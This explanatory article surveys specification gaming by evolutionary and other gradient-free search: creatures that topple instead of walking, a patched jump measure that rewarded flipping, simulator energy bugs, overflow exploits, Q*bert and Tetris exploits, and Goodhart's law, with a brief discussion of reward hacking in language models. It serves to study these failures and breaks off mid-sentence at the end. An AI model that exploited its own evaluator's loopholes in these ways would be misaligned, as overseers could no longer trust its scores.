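# Specification gaming by evolutionary and other gradient-free search

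## What does it mean for a search without gradients to game its objective?

An evolutionary algorithm searches for good designs by generating many candidates, scoring each one, and breeding the next batch from the high scorers. In 1994, the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims used one to evolve simulated creatures built from jointed blocks. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground, hoping that walking would emerge. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from the field, reports that the creatures instead became tall and rigid and got their speed by falling over.

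Researchers call this kind of outcome specification gaming. Much of the recent discussion of it concerns systems that learn by following gradients, which means calculating how a small change in each adjustable number would change the score. Sims's search did not use gradients. Evolutionary algorithms and other gradient-free methods are therefore useful for studying what causes specification gaming, because they keep whatever scores well without calculating a gradient.

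### One generation, step by step

Lehman and colleagues take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the view that evolution occurs wherever there is replication, variation and differential fitness. A computer can supply all three. Suppose the population holds 300 candidates, the size Sims typically used. Each candidate is a data structure, such as a list of numbers, a program, or a graph that describes a body and its wiring. The algorithm first varies these structures by altering entries at random or by splicing together parts of two parents. It then scores every candidate with a fitness function, which turns what the candidate did into a number. For a legged robot, the number might be the distance it walked before it fell. Next, the algorithm keeps the highest scorers (roughly the top fifth, in Sims's case) and discards the rest. The survivors' offspring fill the empty places, with higher scorers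 leaving more offspring, and the cycle starts again.

The fitness function enters this loop only as one number per candidate, and how that number came about doesn't affect what happens next. Variation is random, and a random change to a working design usually makes it worse, so any direction in the search comes from selection. If the algorithm chose which candidates to copy at random, the population would still change from generation to generation, but in no consistent direction.

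Some digital evolution systems have no explicit fitness function. Self-copying programs compete for memory or processor time, and those that manage to copy themselves persist. Lehman and colleagues compare evolution with an explicit fitness function to horse breeding, and evolution without one to natural selection, where nobody has a target outcome in mind.

Several other searches also use only the scores of the candidates they have tried. Random search draws candidates independently and keeps the best. Best-of-n does much the same with a fixed number of draws, usually from a source that already produces plausible candidates, such as a language model that answers one question n times. Hill climbing makes a small change to a single candidate and keeps the change if the score rises. Evolution strategies (ES) score many randomly perturbed copies of one set of parameters, then move the parameters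 towards the perturbations that scored well, which in effect estimates a gradient from samples. MAP-Elites is an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each of many kinds. In one experiment on a six-legged robot, gaits were grouped by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and the algorithm kept the fastest gait it had found in each group.

### Proxies, evaluators and Goodhart's law

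A designer who wants a robot that walks might score candidates by distance walked. That distance is a proxy, a measurable score used in place of the outcome someone wants. A fitness function is a proxy that decides which candidates survive. The evaluator is everything that produces the score, including the formula and the simulator, test suite, game, measuring instrument or judging model that feeds it. A sensible formula can rely on a faulty simulator, so it helps to distinguish the formula from the rest of the evaluator. An exploit is a bug or loophole anywhere in the evaluator, or the behaviour that uses it.

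In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Writers on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial from numerical rewards, more often call this "reward hacking". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of an agent that finds a buffer overflow, a memory bug, in the code of its reward function and uses it to get a very high reward.

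Goodhart's law is older and more general. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is liable to collapse once people use it for control. The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

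Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways the link between proxy and goal can collapse. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, requires only an imperfect proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team chosen by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest are unlikely to be the best. In extremal Goodhart, strong optimisation pushes the search outside the range where proxy and goal were correlated. Sims's toppling creatures fit this fairly well, since speed over the ground is a decent sign of walking among low, jointed creatures but a poor one among tall, tower-like ones.

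Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal were correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a model trained to grade answers may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by that model's scores then yields longer answers that are no better. Adversarial Goodhart, the remaining mechanism, requires a second agent with its own goals, and a list of numbers undergoing mutation does not ordinarily have goals.

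Goodhart's law overlaps with specification gaming, but it concerns a statistical relation that can weaken even when no loophole exists, as with the basketball team, whereas specification gaming is an identifiable behaviour. Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish a "benign" Goodhart effect, in which the proxy stops being informative while the goal keeps rising, from a "strong" one, in which optimising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. A method's Goodhart exposure is how far its results can diverge from the intended outcome because it optimised a proxy.

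### Why gaming needs a designer

Specification gaming is defined by reference to an intended outcome, so whether a behaviour counts as gaming depends on what people wanted. Krakovna and colleagues compare two surprising results. In a simulated Lego task, designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face; the agent raised that face by flipping the block over. In AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move astonished experts and proved pivotal. Both behaviours scored well, and people expected neither. The only difference is that AlphaGo's designers wanted to win at Go, whereas nobody wanted an upside-down block. Krakovna and colleagues place the two on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart.

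Some surprising results of evolutionary search are not exploits, and Lehman and colleagues classify these separately as "legitimate solutions". In one experiment, digital organisms gained fitness by following a trail of nutrients and lost some by stepping off it. They couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected the best organism to overshoot by one step and pay a small penalty. In one run, however, an organism earned a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping exactly at the end of the trail. It solved the problem the researchers had posed better than they had thought possible. If they had wanted an organism that could follow trails of any length, the same organism would look much more like an exploit, because its step count fit only one trail.

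Researchers in the same laboratory can have different purposes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone using Atari games to compare learning algorithms need not care whether a high score came through a loophole, because they are testing how well an algorithm pursues a given score. The loophole does matter to someone who wants the game played properly.

Gaming an objective also requires no plan to cheat. Evolution has no foresight, and a population of block creatures does not intend to deceive anyone. Gaming defeats the designer's purpose, so where nobody set a target, there is nothing to game. The parasites that appeared in Tierra, the biologist Tom Ray's artificial world of self-copying programs, surprised him but violated no specification.

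Whether a result counts as gaming depends on what the researcher wanted, and researchers often discover what they wanted, or at least what they forgot to write down, only when they see the result. This limits the evidence, because readers mostly have to take the researcher's word for what was intended. The classification of borderline results such as the step counter can depend on the researcher's account, though it hardly matters for the toppling creatures.

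### Where a gradient can enter

Systems that "use gradients" vary in what they differentiate, and this determines how much they can learn about their evaluators.

Some systems differentiate the score itself. They can do this when every step from the adjustable numbers, θ, to their score, M(θ), is a smooth calculation that the program can inspect, as when one neural network grades the continuous output of another. The program can then compute ∇M(θ), the slope of the score with respect to each entry of θ, and adjust θ in the direction that raises the score. Any error in the grader is part of M, so the slopes lead towards errors as readily as towards real improvements. If gradients pose a special danger in any kind of system, it should be this kind.

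Policy-gradient methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, work differently. A policy π assigns a probability to each possible action. The training algorithm samples an action a, receives a reward R(a), and changes the policy's parameters in proportion to R(a) ∇ log π(a). Averaged over many samples, this step raises the expected reward. The algorithm differentiates only the policy's log-probability and uses the reward as a multiplier, so the reward can come from a video game, a human judge or a suite of tests without being differentiable. Suppose a language model writes a program that passes eight tests out of ten. Both policy-gradient methods and evolutionary algorithms need only the score, 0.8, and not the workings of the tests. A policy-gradient method uses the score to set how strongly it reinforces the program, while an evolutionary algorithm uses it to determine whether the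 program survives.

Evolutionary algorithms, hill climbing, best-of-n and evolution strategies (ES) do not compute derivatives. ES comes closest because its update approximates a gradient, but it estimates that gradient from scores alone.

Whether selection acts on a proxy is a separate question. The table shows the two questions side by side and adds copying by lottery, where the score has no influence.

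| Method | Differentiates the score? | Differentiates the policy or model? | Favours higher scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on a smooth score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Policy gradient | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | No | No | Yes |
| Evolutionary algorithm, hill climbing, best-of-n | No | No | Yes |
| Copying by lottery | No | No | No |

Gradient ascent fits the last column only loosely, because it increases the score without comparing candidates. A policy gradient, however, weights its samples by their scores, which counts as selection here.

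The formal accounts of Goodhart's law are framed in terms of the last column. In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, which uses no derivatives, a decision-maker keeps every state of a system whose proxy value reaches some threshold. In a footnote, they name evolutionary selection as another important form of the same pressure. Majka and El-Mhamdi likewise represent optimisation in what they call a "mechanism agnostic way", by looking only at cases where the proxy is very high. These definitions show that Goodhart effects without gradients are coherent, but not how common or severe they are in practice.

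### The case for immunity

The opposing intuition is that a learner trained without a gradient, or without an explicit loss, should be immune to Goodhart effects. On this view, a learner exploits a proxy only because something moves it towards the proxy, and in ordinary training the gradient of the loss (the number that training drives down) does this. This is plausible because a gradient carries information about millions of directions at once, including changes too slight for a designer to notice, whereas blind variation has to find the same exploit by luck.

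Some recent work supports the intuition. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking comes not only from imperfect rewards but, more fundamentally, from gradient updates that drift away from the model's "intrinsic learning trajectory" into directions that raise the proxy without improving true performance. This is less clearly an argument for doing without gradients, since the problem it identifies is the direction of the updates. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) is more direct evidence. It applies ES to language models with billions of parameters and reports that ES was "less prone to reward hacking" than reinforcement learning when the aim was to make answers concise. That does not make ES immune, since it still favours high scores.

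Other approaches dispense with the reward function or the loss. In active inference, a theory with roots in neuroscience, an agent acts to bring about the outcomes it already expects and prefers. *Active inference* (2019) claims that the theory "bypasses" the problem of badly specified rewards, because prior beliefs about preferred outcomes replace the reward function. But those preferences have to come from somewhere, and they can be wrong. The same paper states that everything in active inference minimises a quantity called free energy, so the agent still has an objective.

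An update can look Hebbian even when the learning rule is optimizing an objective. Hebbian learning strengthens the connection between two units that are active together, and its rule contains no loss term. But *Emergence of Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Non-Local Learners* (2025) finds that close to stationarity, when training has nearly settled, almost any learning rule with weight decay (a steady shrinking of the connections) will look Hebbian, including ordinary gradient descent.

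The intuition combines two conditions, having no gradient and having no proxy objective, but a method can meet one without the other. An evolutionary algorithm has no gradient but has an explicit proxy. A Hebbian learner may have no loss, but if an experimenter tries fifty variants of the learning rule and keeps the one with the best benchmark result, the experimenter is selecting on a proxy.

Krakovna and colleagues instead attribute gaming to the misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm", and add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. If they are right, comparisons between methods can mislead, because a gradient-free search that games less may simply be a weaker search. Ruling this out requires knowing how high a proxy score each method reached.

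Two changes help distinguish the rival explanations. The first removes the gradient but keeps selection, for instance by running evolution strategies in place of a policy gradient on the same task with the same evaluator. The exploits should largely disappear if the gradient causes them and remain if selection does. Documented exploits by evolutionary searches show that gaming occurs without gradients, and controlled comparisons on a shared score provide evidence of how much the gradient adds. The documented exploits alone cannot show how often gaming occurs, because Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection.

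The other change is to remove or weaken selection on the proxy. An experimenter can choose at random which candidates to copy, keep the best of a smaller sample, or use novelty search, which selects candidates for being different from earlier ones and ignores how well they do the task. The evidence on this change comes from experiments that drop the fitness function and from calculations of how far performance on the goal falls behind the proxy score as selection gets stronger.

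## How have evolved designs scored well without doing the task?

In the simplest cases, the simulator applied its physics correctly and the scoring formula worked as written, but the score measured something other than the intended task.

### Creatures that fell instead of walking

Sims evolved the bodies of simulated creatures together with small networks that controlled the forces at their joints, and measured each creature's average speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues report that he had hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, he got tall bodies that scored well by toppling over. Some also somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

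Taller bodies scored higher because their centre of mass moved further when they fell. When a rigid tower of height H topples about its base, its centre of mass moves sideways by about H/2. Averaged over ten seconds, that is a speed of H/20 per second, so doubling the height roughly doubles the score. A few mutations to the size of the blocks are enough to make a body taller, whereas walking needs several joints to push in the right order, and a partial gait may not move the body at all. Each test also began with the body upright, so the tower started with potential energy that the fall turned into speed.

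Sims still scored speed but changed the start of the test. He first ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk to a stable height, and only then began to score, so that towers collapsed beforehand. Some of the creatures that evolved under this rule crawled like inchworms, some hopped, and others merely wagged an appendage in the air and rocked themselves forward. Sims accepted these too, because he used the word "walking" loosely for any movement over land, but a test for walking on legs would have needed another revision.

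Sims also guarded against some loopholes in the score for swimming. He measured the greatest distance from the starting point, so that swimming in circles earned little. He also gave more weight to speed late in the test, so that one strong push at the beginning was not enough. Both rules added to the formula something that people already understand "swimming" to mean, but they did not prevent all cheating. On his page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims points to a video of outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating". Some of his creatures also exploited errors in the simulated physics, which are a different kind of fault from loopholes in the score.

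### A patch that opened a second loophole

Peter Krcah built on Sims's work, using a different simulator, and tried to breed creatures that jumped as high as possible. His first fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally it also produced a tall, static tower, which scored well because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

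Krcah then changed the measure. At the start of each test, the program identified the block closest to the ground, and the score was the greatest height that block reached. A tower that stood still now scored nothing. Some of the resulting creatures were extremely tall and seemed to have improved their jumps nearly tenfold. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they did not jump. Each had a few large blocks, something like a head, on top of a long thin pole. At the start, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and began to fall head first. As it turned over, the foot, which was the block the program was tracking, swung high into the air.

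The table below compares the two measures on three bodies and adds a measure that Sims used for jumping in 1994. The creature in the first row has the size and jump that Lehman and colleagues report. The 70 cm bodies are illustrative, and the calculations treat each body's mass as evenly spread.

| Body and behaviour | Greatest height of the centre of gravity | Greatest height of the block that started lowest | Greatest height of whichever block is lowest at that moment |
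|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm | about 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| 70 cm tower that stands still | 35 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 70 cm pole that turns upside down | about 35 cm | up to about 70 cm | close to 0 cm |

Under the first measure, turning over does not raise the pole's score, since a tower of the same height does as well by standing still. Selection therefore favoured somersaults only after the patch, which removed the reward for being tall and motionless. A long body was still an advantage, because a longer pole lifts its foot further when it turns over.

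Krcah's second measure was flawed because it picked the lowest block only once, at the start. Let h_i(t) be the height of block i at time t. The measure was the maximum over time of h_k(t), where k is the block with the smallest height at t = 0. The same block was used even when the body was upside down and k had become the highest block. Sims's measure was the maximum over time of min_i h_i(t), which uses whichever block is lowest at each moment. To score well on it, a creature has to get its whole body off the ground. Sims's creatures did this without jumping, by exploiting a bug in how collisions were handled.

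Krcah's patch was sensible, and it stopped the exploit he had seen. But he had, in effect, tested it against one known bad design, and the search went on to try many designs he had not imagined. The problem was not visible in the scores, because a tenfold improvement looked like success. It could be seen only by watching the creatures. Lehman and colleagues do not report a third measure.

### Designs that experts rejected

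Engineers and scientists have had the same problem when evolving designs for practical use. Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues (2007), in *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, proposed replacing the "human expert in the loop" of lens design with an evolutionary algorithm. One of their test problems was the monochromatic quartet, a puzzle from a 1990 lens-design conference. According to *MQUARTET.LEN*, a page from the software vendor Lambda Research, entrants had to find the best lens system with a focal length of 100 mm, a speed of f/3 and a field of 15 degrees, using four elements of a glass called BK7. They submitted 44 designs. The top five were essentially the same, and lens designers have speculated that this shared design is the best possible.

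According to Lehman and colleagues, an earlier non-evolutionary search had identified two families of designs as probably optimal, and the evolved design performed twice as well. The earlier work they cite is about the quartet, so the comparison seems to concern that problem. The evolved design met all the formal specifications, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, 200 times the focal length in the contest rules. A limit on thickness would exclude it, though Lehman and colleagues don't mention such a fix.

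Human entrants had also taken advantage of the same rules, though more mildly, so it would be unfair to attribute this to some peculiarity of evolution. *Monochromatic quartet explained* (1992) concedes that its solution to the puzzle may not be practical, but points out that the problem did not require it to be. A 20-metre lens is arguably a fair entry by the standards of the contest, but it becomes an exploit when somebody wants a lens for a camera.

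The methods differed in how widely they searched. The solution in *Monochromatic quartet explained* drew on existing photographic and microlithographic lenses, and the paper advises designers on choosing a good starting point for local optimisation, which improves a design by small steps. Starting near a lens that has already been built will probably keep the search close to designs that can be built. An evolutionary search that ranges more widely loses this protection. The comparison is loose because the methods differed in many other ways, but it suggests that gradient-free search can sometimes be more exposed to a bad specification because it explores a wider range of designs.

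William Punch, of Michigan State University, worked with physicists who were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. They scored candidates with their well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms, giving lower-energy structures higher fitness. The search returned structures of very low energy in which all the atoms sat at a single point in space.

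Lehman and colleagues do not give the model's equations, but a toy version shows how this could happen. Suppose the total energy is a sum over pairs of atoms, each close pair lowers it, and no term makes it rise sharply when two atoms merge. Each of the 60 atoms in a buckyball has three neighbours, which makes 90 close pairs. If all the atoms occupy the same point, all 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 possible pairs are close.

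One could also call this a simulator bug, although the code did what the physicists had written, and their model was presumably accurate for the arrangements they had checked. The search moved to an arrangement outside that range, as in extremal Goodhart. The physicists then patched the model to prevent atoms from overlapping, and the team ran the search again. It found more structures with very low energy, but these broke a different physical law. After that, the physicists ended the collaboration. The collection cites no separate paper for this episode, so the only source is a first-hand recollection.

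A case from geology is better documented. Geologists set off controlled explosions, record the echoes, and try to infer what lies underground. Marc Schoenauer and his collaborators used an evolutionary algorithm to make this inference and published the work as *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers* (Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues, 1999). They scored each candidate underground layout by a standard geological criterion based on how waves align. The search found layouts with very high scores, which delighted the team. Then an expert looked at the layouts, which were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks, and said that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could take them for a solution.

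The criterion was reasonable, since the echoes should line up if a proposed layout is right. But many different layouts can make the same echoes line up, and geologists would dismiss most of them without a calculation. While geologists were proposing the layouts, the criterion only had to choose among reasonable candidates, but once the evolutionary algorithm was proposing them, it also had to rule out the unreasonable ones. The title of Mansanne and colleagues' paper suggests they came to think that the search had exposed a fault in the fitness function.

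### Constraints that experts leave unwritten

Lehman and colleagues attribute the lens, carbon atom and rock layout results to knowledge that experts take for granted and so leave out of the specification. Nobody tells a lens designer to keep each lens under 20 metres thick, because a thicker one is too ridiculous to come to mind.

A little notation makes the consequence clearer. Let X be the set of designs that the written rules allow, F the smaller set that an expert would accept, and M(x) the score of design x. The expert wants the best design in F. The algorithm looks for the best design in X. Because every member of F is also a member of X,

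max M(x) over X ≥ max M(x) over F.

So leaving out a constraint can never lower the best available score and may raise it a lot. Human designers seldom notice the omission because their training keeps them inside F. Random variation isn't confined to F, so a sufficiently thorough search will tend to end up outside it if the highest scores are there.

Adding the missing constraints sometimes solves the problem. Sims gave zero fitness to any creature whose blocks persistently overlapped, a rule similar to the one the carbon model lacked. In the 1990s professional designers told Peter Bentley, a computer scientist, that evolution could not produce even a table, partly because nobody could specify a meaningful fitness function for one. Bentley had a program score separate properties of a table: whether the upper surface was flat, whether the object stayed upright with a weight on top, and whether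 it was light enough to carry. Several kinds of usable table evolved from random starting designs, and somebody built one that stayed in use for nearly two decades.

Tables are perhaps an easy case, since people can list most of what they want from one. *Emergent Morphology* describes a less successful attempt to do this for evolved walking figures. Its author wanted the figures to move realistically, and added terms to the fitness function that rewarded a figure for holding its head high on average and penalised it for the total distance the head moved. All the populations got better at moving, but some figures swung the head wildly to shift their weight, and others used it as a foot.

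Here the score included the expectation, but selection could still favour figures that violated it. When a fitness function adds up several terms, a figure that loses two points for its head and gains three for its speed ends up with a higher score. Raising the weight on the head terms would prevent that trade, but too high a weight might favour figures that stand still with their heads up. The author remarks that choosing the proportions "is not trivial". Sims's rule against overlapping blocks avoided this problem by giving offending designs a fitness of zero, which no amount of speed could offset. Such a rule works only for faults that a program can recognise.

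Because cost and ease of manufacture are hard to specify in advance, some lens designers instead have the search return many good designs of different kinds, and a person chooses among them. This method again relies on an expert, whom Gagné and colleagues had proposed to replace.

### Surprises that were not exploits

Occasionally a result that looks too good is correct, although researchers learn to distrust such results after enough of these episodes. Babak Hodjat was testing a distributed evolutionary system on the multiplexer problem, in which a program must use some of its inputs as the address of another input and output that input's value. A version with two address inputs and four others, for example, has 64 possible cases. The system produced solutions that seemed to have too few rules to solve the problem. Hodjat's team suspected an error in the fitness calculation and ran a solution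 on every possible case, expecting it to fail, but it got all of them right.

The evolved rules worked partly because the logic engine evaluated them in a certain order. The team wanted correct output, and the test measured that directly on all cases, so the solution was not an exploit, though it resembled one in depending on a detail of the engine that nobody had meant to offer. The same rules might well fail in an engine with a different order, so a user who needed to move them elsewhere would have a legitimate complaint.

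The digital organism that counted its steps along a nutrient trail also did what its designers had asked, unlike Krcah's pole, which achieved its tenfold improvement by falling over. An observer would have seen the organism follow the trail to the end and stop.

Elbow-walking is less clearly a case of specification gaming. Researchers used MAP-Elites to collect fast gaits for a six-legged robot, including a category in which no foot could ever touch the ground. They assumed this was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The evaluator ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's initial stance did not count against it. Lehman and colleagues list the gait among the legitimate solutions, which is reasonable because the team wanted a wide range of gaits for a damaged robot to choose from, and a robot with six broken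 feet could use this one.

People distinguished surprising but good solutions from exploits by checking something other than the score, since both produce high scores. Krcah watched his creatures, a geologist looked at the rocks, and Hodjat's team ran the cases that might have shown a failure.

The exploits required only scores and selection. Krcah's algorithm received a single height for each creature, yet it eventually produced a top-heavy body with a long pole and a well-timed kick. Biologists see much the same when they breed proteins in the laboratory, without a computer. Lehman and colleagues report that the biologists' first rule is "you get what you select for". The property they want is often slow and difficult to measure, so they select for a proxy that is easier to measure. The resulting molecules often satisfy the proxy but differ from what the biologists wanted.

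## How has search exploited bugs in simulators, games and hardware?

Some of Sims's early simulated swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small parts of their bodies very quickly, because errors in his simulator added energy to the motion. Speed is a reasonable score for a swimmer as long as the simulated water behaves like water. The fault was in the simulator, and nobody would have found it by asking whether speed was the right thing to measure.

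### Free energy in simulated physics

A physics simulator advances in small time steps. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims at first used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This worked well for ordinary motion, but errors could build up when something moved fast.

A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows why. Its total energy should stay constant, but if it oscillates at angular frequency ω and the simulator takes steps of length Δt, the simplest form of Euler's method multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step. When ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by about 1% over 100 steps, which few people would notice. A weight that oscillates ten times as fast gains 1% at each step and has about 2.7 times its original energy after 100 steps. Sims's creatures were more complicated, but the same sort of error would favour rapid twitching, and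 small parts are probably the easiest to twitch.

Sims's jumping creatures benefited from a different bug, in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the resulting error threw it into the air. After he fixed these bugs, the search produced other ways of moving that obeyed the simulated laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and his collaborators evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated the time step each robot needed, treating robots with more cells as less stable and giving them shorter steps. The search then produced robots with only a few cells, for which the simulator took long steps. Between steps, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them out, which made the robot vibrate and drift quickly across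 the floor.

The size of the error depends on how the simulator handles contact. Simulators commonly treat the ground as a spring. If the spring has stiffness k and a cell arrives at speed v, the cell can sink by up to vΔt within one time step Δt before the simulator reacts, giving the spring up to ½k(vΔt)² of energy that the robot never supplied. Doubling the time step would quadruple this energy. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the simulator chose its time step. The original rule had let a robot's body determine how accurately it was simulated, so selecting for speed also selected for bodies that were simulated inaccurately.

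In 1997 the software engineer Robert Feldt was evolving programs to stop aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the program adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft quickly but smoothly. Feldt expected to wait many generations for a good program, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator.

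The programs were creating enormous forces. The force calculated when the hook caught the cable was sometimes too large for the simulator to store, so it rolled over to zero. A 16-bit whole number, for example, can hold values up to 65,535, and adding one more turns it into 0. Because the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot, a force of zero earned a perfect score for a landing that would have been disastrous. Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but floating-point numbers normally overflow to infinity, while whole numbers roll over. Their account may leave out a conversion between the two. The episode led to ideas about deliberately using evolution to find software bugs, and Feldt's papers on this became early works in search-based software engineering.

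A simulator bug can also make a task harder than researchers intended. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a point in midair. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long, because the change had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved networks still reached the target legitimately, by turning the elbow slowly away and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. The researchers examined the arm because progress was slow, and would not have found the bug from the final scores alone.

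### Games that crashed, looped or paused

Miikkulainen also taught an artificial-intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin, which in 1997 held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One student entry was an evolved neural network that passed its chosen coordinates through an exponential function, so it could pick squares extremely far away. Networks that opened with such a move won many games because the opposing programs expanded their stored copy of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. A program that stored every square of a rectangular board would need a trillion cells to include a move a million squares away both horizontally and vertically.

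The bug was in the other students' programs, which were part of the evaluator because their crashes counted as losses. Those wins were enough for an entrant who wanted to win the tournament, but someone who wanted a strong tic-tac-toe player would have learned very little from them.

The Atari game Q\*bert contained a bug that apparently went unnoticed for decades. The player hops between platforms while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used a simple evolution strategy to train a neural network to play it from the screen image. In each round they made 798 randomly perturbed copies of the network, which had about 1.7 million parameters, and let each copy play one game. They then moved the parameters θ towards the 50 copies with the highest scores:

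θ_new = θ + σ (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here ε₁ is the random perturbation that produced the best copy, ε₂ is the one that produced the next best, and so on. The number σ sets the size of the perturbations. The weights w add up to 1 and are larger for higher-ranked copies.

One of the resulting players collected some points, stopped trying to finish the level and waited for an enemy to come close. It then jumped off the platform, the enemy followed it and died, and the player repeated this over and over. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player lost a life each time but earned enough points for killing the enemy to gain a new one. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and his co-author Hutter, instead describe a known bug that stopped the game from counting the player's death. If the earlier account is right, the game may have worked as its programmers intended, and the player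 exploited a loophole in the rules rather than a bug.

The training setup also helped, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not end an episode when the player first died. They wanted to allow strategies that spanned several lives. An episode could last 25,000 decisions, each held for four frames, so the player could repeat its cycle for up to 100,000 frames. Ending the episode at the first death would have removed the reward for this loop and for any legitimate strategy that sacrificed a life.

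Another player completed the first level of Q\*bert and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the next level, and nobody involved could explain why. The platforms started to blink, and the player's score rose to almost a million before the episode ended. The previous best was about 24,000. The game's display could show only up to 99,999, so it rolled over repeatedly. Lehman and colleagues report that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

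The exploit was less reliable than the record suggests. The same trained network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games, which differed in a random delay at the start. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report three five-hour training runs on Q\*bert for this method. One averaged 263,242 points, about what eight games near a million and 22 poor ones would give. The others averaged 16,673 and 5,137. They list the discovery of bugs among the paper's contributions, which makes sense because they wanted to show what a simple search could do.

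In the video game NERO, players train robots by evolving them as the game runs. They can set up walls so that the robots learn to walk around them. During development, however, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and carried them straight up the walls. The team fixed the bug before releasing the game in 2005, and the robots then evolved to walk around the walls.

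Tom Murphy's program for playing Nintendo games used a different kind of search and derived its objective from recordings of human play. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) was written for a humorous conference, but the program it describes was real. The console has 2,048 bytes of general memory, where games store values such as the score, the number of lives and the player's position. Murphy briefly recorded himself playing each game, and his program searched the recording for lists of memory locations whose values tended to rise.

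The program compared these values in order, as a dictionary compares letters. With the list ⟨world, level⟩, for instance, reaching world 2, level 1 counts as progress over world 1, level 4, even though the level number is lower. The program collected many such lists and gave more weight to those whose values rose most between the start and end of the recording. It then counted a rise in these values as progress in a new game.

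To choose its moves, the program kept 40 "futures", sequences of button presses between 50 and 800 frames long. It took the first ten frames of each as a candidate move, then used an emulator, a program that imitates the console, to try every candidate followed by every future. It therefore simulated up to 1,600 continuations to choose a sixth of a second of play. It committed to the candidate that led to the most progress, discarded the worst futures and replaced some with altered copies of the best. The method is mainly a search ahead through possible moves, though the replacement step resembles evolution.

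The program played Tetris very badly. Placing a piece earns a few points, so it piled pieces up quickly and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed Start and left the game paused. Start was among its available moves because Murphy had needed the button to get through the menus in his recording. Pausing also did well on the learned objective, or at least better than losing. Murphy thought that paused states in another game, Bubble Bobble, probably looked like modest progress because some values in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising. The same explanation would fit Tetris.

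The fault was in the learned measure, which did not separate progress from the passage of time. Tetris itself was working correctly. Murphy had met the same fault during development, when futures consisting only of waiting took over the search, so he limited how much weight any short sequence of presses could gain and kept some futures completely random. He was reluctant to ban the Start button because in Bubble Bobble the program had paused for about a thousand frames to wait for a good future, then resumed and killed three monsters.

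The program also exploited a bug in Super Mario Bros. The game counts Mario as stomping on an enemy if he is moving downwards when they touch, even if the enemy is above him. In one run, Mario bounced off an enemy that was about to land on his head and reached a platform that he would otherwise have missed.

### Circuits that used the room around them

Some researchers avoid simulators by building each candidate circuit in reconfigurable hardware and measuring it. This guarantees that the physics is correct, but the instruments and the laboratory then also affect each circuit's score.

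Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, without using the capacitors that normally set the timing. He connected ten transistors to a board of programmable switches and had an evolutionary algorithm choose the connections. The target was 25 kHz, or 25,000 cycles per second. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a fitness function that, for frequencies above 60 Hz, had this form:

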